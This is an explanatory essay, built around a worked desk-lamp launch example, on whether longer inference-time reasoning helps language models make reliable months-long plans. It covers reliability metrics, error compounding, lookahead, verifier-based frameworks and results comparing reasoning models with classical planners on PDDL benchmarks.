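# Does longer reasoning at inference time let AI systems plan reliably over months?

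## What does the question ask?

Inference-time reasoning is the computation that a trained language model spends on a problem before or between its answers, mostly by writing out intermediate text. It became a product feature in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well, to train the model to reason at length before replying. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was not working. A good planner does the same things. This raises the question of whether a model that reasons for longer can plan work that runs for months, and whether anyone could safely act on the plan.

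An example helps distinguish the terms. A small company wants to sell a desk lamp. It is 1 March, and the lamp has to be on show at a trade fair on 1 September, 184 days away. The company has $120,000. It needs to pay an engineer $40,000 over five months from 1 April to finish the circuit board, and a salesperson $15,000 over three months from 1 June. A supplier will make the moulds and the first batch for $55,000, which leaves $10,000 for everything else. A second supplier could do the same work faster for $15,000 more. Both suppliers take payment on delivery. The owner types all of this into a reasoning model and asks for a plan.

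### How a reasoning model arrives at a plan

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. It produces them one at a time, and each depends on all the text so far, so the model can use its earlier notes in what it writes later. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write a long chain of such notes before its answer. For the lamp, the model might schedule the moulds before the first batch, add up the lead times, find that the salesperson would start work with no samples to show, go back and move the sample order earlier, and add up the costs again. It would then write its answer, perhaps two pages long.

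The owner sees those two pages and at most a summary of the chain. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the chain can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI bills as output even though customers cannot read them. Its current models can also resume reasoning in the middle of a job, for instance after a search returns a result.

Reasoning effort is a setting that changes how much a model reasons without changing the model. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model offers all of them. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects every token of the response, including calls to outside tools, and a lower level means fewer of those calls. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the amount of reasoning still varies between requests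 at the same level, and an easy request may get none. If the owner tries "low" and then "max" and the later plan is better, the cause may be longer reasoning, or the model may have looked more things up.

Researchers who control the software that runs a model can control the length of its reasoning more directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes "budget forcing", in which the program suppresses the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that the reasoning continues, or inserts the marker early to end it.

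### Longer chains, more attempts, more acting

Suppose the owner will pay for ten times the computation. The model could use it all on one chain of reasoning ten times as long, with each part building on the parts before it. That might be enough for the model to test its fallback and notice that the faster supplier costs $15,000 more when only $10,000 is left. The owner's brief contained all the information needed to catch this error.

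The money could also buy ten separate plans, of which the owner keeps one. For a mathematics problem, a program can take the most common answer. Two launch plans will rarely match, so the benefit depends on a verifier, a program or person able to tell a good plan from a bad one. A fair comparison between these uses of computation must spend the same amount on each. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does this by collecting many answers from a model that does not reason at length, until they total about as many tokens as one reasoned answer, and then taking a majority vote.

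The model can also act more before it commits itself. For example, it can write to the supplier for a dated quotation, read the fair's rules for exhibitors, and then revise. A model that acts through tools is usually called an agent. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) treat acting more as a separate dimension from thinking longer, because each interaction can bring in new information, while longer thinking only reworks what the agent already has. In their example, an agent booking a hotel may reason deeply about one option and miss a better one that it never looked at.

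All of this consumes tokens, so the bills look alike, and a report that a system did better when it "thought more" can refer to any of it. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode, separate from the effort setting, and describes it only as performing more model work. The question here is about the longer chain. Extra attempts and extra acting could also explain an improvement, so researchers have to rule them out before crediting the reasoning.

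### Plan, execution and replanning

A plan is a course of action set before the work begins, including the order of steps, resources, deadlines and fallbacks. Execution means carrying out those steps. Replanning means revising the plan during execution in response to what has happened.

Suppose the supplier writes on 20 May that the moulds will be three weeks late. The plan of 1 March might contain the line "if there are no samples by 20 May, switch to the faster supplier and start the salesperson on 1 July". The later start saves $5,000, which together with the reserve just covers the faster supplier's higher price. If the owner switches because the plan says to, the owner is still executing the plan. If the plan has no such line and the model works out the switch on the day, that is replanning. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) separates planning from execution in its instructions to an agent,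 which first writes a high-level plan and then takes actions one at a time. In one version, the agent reviews its observations and plans again at regular intervals.

The outcome of a launch is therefore weak evidence about the plan. The lamp may reach the fair because the owner fixed a poor plan four times, or miss it because of bad luck despite a good plan. To judge the plan, someone has to grade it before the work starts, or else hold constant the people who carry it out and how they respond to surprises. The original plan matters more when more of it is hard to undo. Hiring an engineer, for example, is harder to reverse than the wording of an advertisement.

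Months-long plans are also made under partial observability, meaning the planner cannot see everything that determines the outcome. The lamp company's owner does not know how full the supplier's order book is, whether the engineer is weighing another offer, or what visitors to the fair would pay for a lamp. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reproduces this condition in a simulation where an agent runs a software company for 500 days, with customers' satisfaction and willingness to pay hidden from it. The agent has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and simulated social media posts, while the effects of its decisions arrive late and the market keeps changing.

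### How long is six months?

A plan's horizon is how far ahead it reaches, and the answer depends on the unit.

The lamp plan might have 40 steps, or several thousand if every email counts, and it spans 184 days. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, counts a month as 167 working hours. At that rate, the engineer's five months come to 835 hours and the salesperson's three to 501. If the owner gives a quarter of six months, that adds about 250, so the launch takes nearly 1,600 hours of skilled human work. Writing the plan would take an experienced product manager perhaps 16 hours.

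These measures can differ even more for a single item. Ordering the moulds and waiting for them is one step and about an hour of work, but it takes ten weeks. Typing 300 shop addresses into a spreadsheet is 300 steps and takes a day. A system could be excellent at long sequences of steps without ever having handled a ten-week wait during which the facts change.

The unit matters because the best-known measure in this area uses working hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Models usually finish much faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model runs. METR would not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. By the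 same reasoning, the lamp launch is not a 1,600-hour task, because the engineer and the salesperson work in parallel for three months.

Dividing a time horizon by 167 therefore does not give the number of months over which a model can plan. METR itself warns against reading much into a horizon of months or years. Its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people, and METR is unsure whether a model with a three-year horizon could work without a manager's feedback. At the task length where a model's success rate is 50%, it completes some tasks every time, fails others every time, and varies on the rest, so 50% is not its chance of success on every task of that length.

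### Two claims that need different evidence

The question in the title contains two claims. One is that more thinking improves plans. The other is that the resulting plans are reliable.

A test of whether reasoning helps should vary only the amount of reasoning and keep the same model, brief and harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions). Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* by varying the effort setting while holding tasks, prompts and harness fixed. Comparing a new reasoning model with an older model without reasoning doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the developer changed much else between them.

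Reliability is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard. Measuring it requires a standard and enough attempts, but no comparison. Professional standards for plans are stricter, but a minimal standard for the lamp plan might be that every step comes after whatever it depends on, that the company never runs out of cash, and that it can afford the fallback.

Longer reasoning might improve a model's plans from hopeless to mediocre without making them reliable. A model might also plan reliably at its lowest reasoning setting and gain nothing from a higher one.

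An average can mislead. In this invented example, a grader marks five plans for the lamp at each effort setting, out of 100, with a pass mark of 75. The low-effort plans score 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68, an average of 64. The high-effort plans score 70, 72, 73, 74 and 96, an average of 77. The high-effort average is 13 points higher and above the pass mark, but four of the five plans still fail.

Pass rates can mislead in a similar way when there are several briefs. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gives the usual formulas. In them, sᵢⱼ is the score of task i on attempt j, N is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts at each task, and τ is the pass mark. 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

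- Average score = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ
- Pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ τ], the share of tasks with at least one pass
- Pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[minⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ τ], the share of tasks with a pass on every attempt

Now take four briefs, with three attempts at each.

| Brief | Passes out of 3, low effort | Passes out of 3, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 3 | 2 |
| Café | 1 | 2 |
| Web shop | 0 | 2 |
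| Evening course | 0 | 2 |
| Share of all attempts that pass | 33% | 67% |
| Pass@3 | 50% | 100% |
| Pass^3 | 25% | 0% |

High effort doubles the share of passing plans, and every brief now gets a good plan at least once. But no brief gets one every time, and the lamp company, which did at low effort, is worse off. Sun and colleagues point out that a higher total can hide failures on tasks the lower setting had solved, and that "no user receives the expectation", because a user gets one run. They also caution that a reversal may be chance when there are few attempts, as in this table. If the lamp brief really had an 80% pass rate at both settings, three attempts would give three passes about 51% of the time and exactly two about 38% of the time.

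Researchers use "reliability" in different senses. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reserves the word for success on every repeated run and treats the average success rate as a measure of capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes consistency of outcomes across repeated attempts among its measures, and an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent in that sense. For an owner who needs a single plan, the average success rate is the most useful figure. The stricter measures also show whether failures are concentrated in particular briefs or spread across all of them.

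The pass rate required depends on the stakes. METR suggests that some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is hard, are worth automating only at 98% or better. A launch plan fits that description fairly well, since a mistake made in March may not show until August. Establishing a 98% pass rate with the usual 95% confidence takes at least 149 trials, all of them passes, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. For 99%, the same calculation gives 299, close to METR's estimate of about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length.

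### The kinds of evidence

No company is going to run 149 six-month launches to test this, so most of the evidence comes from substitutes. Formal planning problems state every rule and let a program check every step. They give clear pass rates, and researchers can vary the reasoning alone, but they leave out unexpected events such as a late supplier. Effort comparisons hold the model fixed, which is necessary for measuring the benefit of thinking, but the effort setting also changes how the model acts, and the tasks are far shorter than a launch. Time horizons measure how much skilled work a system can complete, mostly in software. Expert grades of written plans assess the plan separately from luck and execution, but the graders have to guess what would have happened.

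Simulated companies can run for a year or more of simulated time, and researchers can repeat the runs. But the researchers write the rules of the simulated world, and the final bank balance combines planning, execution and replanning into one score. Trials in real businesses involve real suppliers and customers, but there are few such trials, and researchers hardly ever repeat one in the same business with the model reasoning less.

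## How could more thinking improve a plan, and what can it not supply?

One bad step can ruin a long plan, so the simplest benefit of extra reasoning would be fewer bad steps. Longer reasoning might also let a model look further ahead or compare more alternatives before choosing one. All of these gains depend on conditions that a real plan may not meet, and none of them gives the model facts it lacked.

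### Catching mistakes

Suppose each step of a plan is wrong with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single wrong step ruins the plan. A plan of L steps then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^L.

| Steps in the plan | Success if 1% of steps are wrong | Success if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

With a 1% error rate per step, the 500-step plan has a 0.7% chance of success. The right-hand column shows how often the same planner would succeed if it reviewed its work and corrected 90% of its errors. For the 500-step plan, the chance of success would rise to about 61%.

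That is a large gain, but 61% is still far below the 98% that METR suggests for critical work that is hard to check. To reach 98% over 500 steps, the planner could make only about one error per 25,000 steps, so its checks would have to catch 99.6% of the original mistakes.

Checking can also make a plan worse. If a second look corrects 90% of the errors but introduces errors into 1% of the correct steps, the error rate rises back to about 1.1%. The 500-step plan then succeeds 0.4% of the time, less often than with no checking. Extra reasoning therefore helps only if the model can tell its good steps from its bad ones.

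Errors in a real plan are rarely independent, because they tend to share causes. If the model allows six weeks for the lamp's moulds when they take ten, its dates for the samples, the salesperson's start and the first batch will all be wrong. Because errors cluster like this, the formula underestimates how many plans succeed. If the model makes no errors on half of all briefs and errs on 2% of steps on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but about half of its 500-step plans succeed.

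Shared causes also make checking less effective than the table suggests. If a model rechecks its dates but still assumes the six weeks, it will confirm them all. The formula does not account for errors that cause further errors, or for harmless ones, such as a mistyped email address that the owner can fix in a minute.

### Looking past the next step

Lookahead means judging an action by simulating what would follow from it. Suppose the trade fair offers new exhibitors a free stand in one of two halls. Hall A is expected to draw 5,000 visitors and Hall B 1,000, but the fair's rules, which the owner has pasted into the brief, forbid exhibitors in Hall A to take orders. The owner would expect $40,000 of orders in Hall B. A planner that compares the halls by visitor numbers picks A and gets no orders, while one that simulates one more step, the selling, picks B.

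Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language models fail at long tasks because their reasoning works like the planner that picks Hall A. They study worlds in which every action has one certain result. They define a reasoning-based policy as one that scores each available action on the current step alone and takes the highest score. From this they prove three propositions:

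1. Choosing step by step can be arbitrarily bad. For any plan of at least two steps and any sum M, there is a world in which this policy earns nothing while the best plan earns at least M. The proof has the same structure as the two halls, with M in place of the $40,000.
2. Keeping more candidates does not cure the problem. Beam search carries forward the best few partial plans, ranked by their step scores so far. If nine halls forbid orders and all of them draw more visitors than the one that allows them, a planner that keeps eight candidates has already discarded the only good one.
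3. One step of lookahead can be enough. In worlds like these, a planner that also counts the reward from the following step chooses correctly, while every planner that relies on step scores alone earns nothing.

These worst-case results show that such worlds exist, but not how often a planner meets one. Another proposition covers planners that look only k steps ahead in a plan of H steps. In the worst case, such a planner loses at least R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ compared with the best plan, where R is the largest reward available at any step and the brackets mean rounding down. For a 40-step launch plan, this minimum loss is nine times the largest reward with three steps of lookahead, and three times with twelve.

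To see whether models fall into such traps in practice, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answer questions by moving through a graph of linked facts. The portion of the graph they gave it always contained a path to the right answer, so missing data could not explain a failure. They kept the model and the scoring the same and changed only the rule for choosing the next link. With one agent framework, on the questions that needed the longest paths of two main sets, accuracy was 46.9% for step-by-step choice, 51.3% for beam search and 52.7% for a two-step lookahead. The first move mattered most. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the strategies performed equally well, and when they forced a move into a trap, all of them failed.

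The paper's own method, FLARE, looks ahead more thoroughly. At each decision, a language model proposes up to eight actions, and the program runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. A language model then compares and scores the complete simulated paths, and the program passes each score back to the actions on that path. The agent takes only the best first action, then plans again from the new position.

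FLARE raised Llama's accuracy on the same questions to 58.1%, about level with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, choosing step by step (58.2%). Across three sets of questions it also changed how the failures happened:

| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
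| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps at the first step than plain step-by-step choice did, so comparing more options by the wrong measure made the first step worse. Even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of its first errors.

The argument's weak point is that it defines reasoning as greedy, step-by-step choice. The four models in the main experiments (two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) are also not reasoning models. A reasoning model can write "Hall A has more visitors, but we could not take orders there" and change its choice before it answers. The propositions don't rule this out, because a chain of reasoning that simulates and compares consequences already does what the paper calls planning.

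One of the paper's own results supports this. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. Wang and colleagues say the trained agent has partial lookahead.

The paper's results therefore support a narrower claim than its title makes. Using extra tokens to refine the score of the next step helps little, but using them to work out consequences can help a lot. In the paper's tests, step-by-step choice gained almost nothing from a larger token budget, while FLARE kept improving. How much of each a given model does in its chain of thought depends on its training.

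Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested part of this directly in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. They trained models in artificial worlds, such as a fantasy alchemy workshop where an agent combines items by fixed recipes to make a target item. Some models learned to write out how each action would change the situation, while others learned to name the next action straight away. The models that wrote out the changes did better on longer plans.

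That is evidence that text inside a chain can serve as a simulator, though lookahead requires comparing the alternatives as well as predicting what each action leads to. The training data also mattered. Models that had practised only the single skills struggled to combine them into long plans, and a small number of long examples helped substantially.

### Proposing many plans and keeping one

A model can also draft several complete plans, either in separate attempts or one after another in the same chain. If each draft is good with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drafts is good is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 10%, that chance is 65% with ten drafts, 90% with 22 and 99% with 44.

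But the owner can launch only one draft, and a draft picked at random has a 10% chance of being good no matter how many there are. The formula describes the owner's result only if a perfect verifier chooses the draft.

With an imperfect verifier, generating more drafts soon stops helping. Suppose 10% of drafts are good, and the verifier accepts all of those and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts ten good plans and nine bad ones, so an accepted plan is good about 53% of the time. Another thousand drafts would not change that rate. For 98% of accepted plans to be good, the verifier could accept only about 0.2% of the bad ones. And if q, the chance that a draft is good, is close to zero for a particular brief, there may be no good plan among the drafts.

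Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are good at suggesting candidate plans. In their LLM-Modulo framework, a model drafts a plan and outside critics examine it. Hard critics are programs that test whether each step is possible, the timing works and the resources suffice. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the model for another draft. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic has passed it, so a released plan is correct as far as those critics' rules go.

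They report that the model solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks in a given order, within 15 rounds. In each round, a program called VAL checked the model's draft and returned the errors it found. The model reached 70% in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions in Blocksworld, it solved only about 10%, because it seldom proposed a correct plan. A perfect verifier does not help when q is this close to zero.

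The group had tried using GPT-4 as its own critic on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at recognising a correct colouring than at producing one. As in the harmful checking described above, self-criticism made the results worse than a single attempt, because GPT-4 passed over correct colourings it had already found.

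Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, argue that a model can improve its own plans by criticizing them one action at a time. For each action, the model checks that the required conditions hold and writes down the resulting situation. If it finds a fault, it writes a new plan using the failed one and the criticism. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised the success rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of 2024, from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside verifier. Voting among five such critiques brought the results close to those with a perfect checker.

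The gains were smaller on harder problems. On a version of Logistics with up to eight packages, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 32.8%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld. The prompts also stated every rule of the puzzle, which gave the model a full list of what to check. Bohnet and colleagues concede that conventional planning programs still do better on complex formal problems.

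This result contradicts the flat claim that models cannot check their own plans, and one argument for that claim predates reasoning models. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system which takes the same time over every token, however hard the question, cannot be doing principled reasoning. They anticipate the objection that a model can write out its working, and reply that asking it to do so changes the question. That reply works for the prompting techniques of the time, but not for reasoning models, which write longer chains of reasoning for harder questions without any change to the prompt.

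The argument for using an outside checker is stronger than the argument against the models. A self-critic that gets 89.3% of puzzles right still can't guarantee that any single plan is correct. For the lamp company, a short program could add up the payments and reject any fallback that exceeds the budget. Any reasoning model can write such a program, and the owner can test it.

But the owner cannot write a program that tells whether the engineer will stay or whether visitors will like the lamp. Bohnet and colleagues object to relying on perfect verifiers for this reason, calling them unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest. Kambhampati and colleagues partly agree. They say that in real planning, such as NASA's mission planning, critics can at best certify that they have no objection. They also warn that a plan containing only general knowledge about plans of its kind may look sensible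 to a lay reader but fail because its parts interfere with one another, as when the salesperson starts work with no samples to show.

### Too many plans to search

No planner can search every possible plan. With three options at each of 40 steps, there are about 12 billion billion possible launch plans. If a model needed 100 tokens to consider each one, 50,000 tokens of reasoning would cover 500 of them. Even in a small search, FLARE needed nearly three times as many tokens to reach about the same accuracy when Wang and colleagues removed its limit on the number of actions it considers.

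Some problems may have no good shortcut. Graph colouring is NP-complete, which means a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Scheduling jobs that compete for the same people and machines is at least as hard in general. A longer chain of reasoning adds a fixed amount of search, while the number of possibilities multiplies with every step.

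This limit probably matters less for the lamp launch than you might expect from the figures. Worst-case hardness describes the hardest problems of a given size, but most of the launch's steps have to happen in a fixed order, with the moulds made before the batch and the batch before the fair. An experienced product manager can write a workable plan in two days without searching billions of billions of possibilities. If part of a schedule is hard to work out, the model can hand that part to a conventional solver.

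### Can a chain be too long?

The arguments so far suggest that extra thinking might be wasted, but not that it would hurt much if the model checks competently. In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that every prompt has a limit on how long a model can usefully reason about it, and that reasoning past that limit does hurt.

They reject the assumption that errors are independent. Each step of a chain becomes input for the next, so a small deviation can grow. In their model, every step multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ and adds fresh random noise with variance σ². Reasoning breaks down when the accumulated error passes a tolerance Ψ. Writing λ for the natural logarithm of ρ, they derive the longest useful chain:

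N* ≈ (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

Suppose, for illustration, that each step enlarges the inherited error by about 5% (λ = 0.05) and the tolerance is 100 times the noise of one step. The limit is then about 24 steps, and doubling the tolerance extends it only to 31. If errors added up without growing, the limit would be 100 steps.

The formula assumes that errors grow. Li and colleagues call this typical of complex tasks, but checking might change it. If each step instead shrank the inherited error by 5%, the accumulated error would level off at about ten times the noise of one step, and the chain would never reach its limit. The formula therefore describes a model that doesn't correct itself, and how well a reasoning model corrects its errors remains an open question.

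In their experiments on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as a model sampled more parallel chains or searched a tree of partial solutions more deeply. They also found that models did well with chains of fewer than 20 steps and that success dropped below 10% beyond that. However, models may simply produce longer chains on harder problems, in which case the difficulty, not the length, would explain the drop.

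Their remedy, Halo, estimates the model's uncertainty from how widely its attention spreads over the earlier text. When the running total passes a threshold, the program has the model summarise its progress, deletes the old working and restarts from the question and the summary. They report that this raises a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Omni-MATH from 12.5% to 42.7%. However, the same paper also gives a score of 76.8% on that benchmark for a Llama model of that size using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and does not explain the difference. The work is a preprint, and nearly all of its models are older ones without reasoning training. It is a reason to test whether longer thinking backfires, but only weak evidence that this happens in current systems.

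### Facts that are not in the brief

The brief can't include how full the mould supplier's order book is, because the owner doesn't know. With careful thinking, a model can still work out that the whole launch depends on one supplier, estimate how often suppliers of this kind deliver late, and prepare a fallback. Suppose the chance of a serious delay is 20%, missing the fair would cost the company $40,000 of orders, and switching to the faster supplier in time would cost $15,000. Thinking ahead to prepare the fallback would cut the expected loss from $8,000 to $3,000 without requiring any new facts.

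What the model cannot do is find out whether this supplier will be late. Its chain comes from the brief, from what it learned in training and from the chance involved in choosing tokens, and none of these has any further connection with the supplier's order book. In the notation of probability,

P(late | brief, training, chain) = P(late | brief, training).

Longer reasoning can correct a careless estimate of 5% to the 20% that the available evidence supports, but it cannot provide a definite yes or no. An email to the supplier might get that answer in an afternoon. With an answer in March, the owner might still find another supplier at the ordinary price and also save the $15,000.

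*When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, 2026) measured how much access to outside facts can help. GPT-4o answered questions about historical and other events, first in a single reply from memory and then by planning, querying a public database and revising its plan. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, while the average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to about 317. On a second task, writing persuasive replies to Reddit posts, planning and web search brought no consistent gain. However, the study scored those replies by how many words they shared with human-written replies, which is a poor measure of persuasion.

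The comparison is rough because the final figures rest on 40 questions per task, and the researchers had already used half of those questions to adjust their prompts. They also added the planning and the database together, so the 20-point gain can't be attributed to the database alone. Still, the pattern makes sense, because looking things up helps when the answer is a fact the model does not have.

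Some facts about the launch don't exist yet on 1 March. If the supplier's press breaks down on 3 May, no enquiry in March could have revealed it, and the fallback will work only if someone asks about the samples in time. Careful reasoning can put that question into the plan, along with a request for photographs of the moulds in mid-April. It can also show that 20 May is the last safe day to switch, and that the supplier's progress needs a weekly call but the packaging colour doesn't. The owner, or an agent with access to email, then has to make these enquiries.

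## Can reasoning models plan when every rule is known?

Formal planning problems state every fact and rule that affects the outcome, so the planner doesn't need to gather information, and missing information can't explain a bad plan. If longer reasoning helps with planning at all, the benefit should appear on these problems.

### States, actions and goals

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, describes a formal planning problem as having an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. The initial state lists the facts true at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

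Suppose the lamp company has one van, and its goal is to get its samples and display stand to the trade fair. The van and the stand are at the workshop, and the samples are at the factory. Roads join the factory to the workshop and the workshop to the fair, but no road runs directly from the factory to the fair.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Van is at A; a road joins A and B | Van is at B | Van is at A |
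| Load X at A | Van is at A; X is at A | X is in the van | X is at A |
| Unload X at A | Van is at A; X is in the van | X is at A | X is in the van |

Seven actions solve it:

1. Drive from the workshop to the factory.
2. Load the samples.
3. Drive from the factory to the workshop.
4. Load the stand.
5. Drive from the workshop to the fair.
6. Unload the samples.
7. Unload the stand.

A checking program such as VAL starts with the list of initial facts. For each action, it looks for the action's preconditions in the list, rejects the plan if one is missing, and otherwise updates the list. After the last action, it compares the list with the goal. A plan that began by loading the samples would fail at once, because the van isn't at the factory. A plan without steps 4 and 7 would pass the check for every action but fail at the end, because the stand would still be in the workshop.

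A classical planner is a program that searches for such plans. In satisficing planning, any valid plan will do. Optimal planning requires the best plan by a given measure, such as the fewest steps, and that plan is usually much harder to find.

### Block stacking, 2022 to 2024

Early results for language models were poor. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported scores for ten models without reasoning training on 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35%, and the best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, no model reached 5%.

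*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in 20 models of the same kind. The best model wrote a valid plan for about 17% of 160 problems, while a classical planner solved 86%.

OpenAI's o1-preview did far better. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the names were replaced with random strings, it solved 37.3%. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps each.

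It was also bad at noticing when no plan could work. Given 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible and produced complete plans for 54. A launch planner with this weakness might write a schedule that the budget can't cover.

The o1-preview runs cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. The group's follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described reasoning models as much better generators of candidate plans, "but still fallible". These results are now dated, since the models are from 2024.

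### Competing with classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since revised to add newer models. They took eight domains, or kinds of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, to reduce the risk that the tasks had appeared in a model's training data. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks.

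Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, solved the most.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaningless names |
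|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 3 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 6 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 6 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
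| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 3 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 2 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360 tasks) | 234 | 20 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which is a small lead when each model had only one attempt. The lead also disappears when Gemini is compared with all three planners together. Running all three would solve at least 253 tasks, the total for the best planner in each domain.

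The model did best on repetitive tasks, such as making sandwiches and tightening nuts. It did worst relative to the planners in Rovers, where several vehicles collect samples, take photographs and send back data. Rovers may be the closest of the eight domains to a project with several people working at once. But Transport also involves several vehicles, and the model nearly matched the planners there.

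In the last column, random strings replaced the names of all objects, facts and actions. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the change, while GPT-5 fell from 205 tasks solved to 152 and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks.

Recognising familiar puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Corrêa and colleagues found from its reasoning text that it often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport by their structure, despite the random names, but never identified the other four domains. With the random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of domains.

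Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names (39) than with ordinary ones (35).

Several valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. A long plan can be easy to write, though. An elevator can carry passengers one at a time, with about four actions for each, and the plan is valid as long as everyone arrives. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement, which works for any number of blocks. The long plans are still evidence that a model can sometimes track hundreds of changes without a mistake.

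Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly fewer tasks when the names were random, even though it used many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The random names made the tasks harder, so this drop isn't evidence against longer reasoning.

The planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time.

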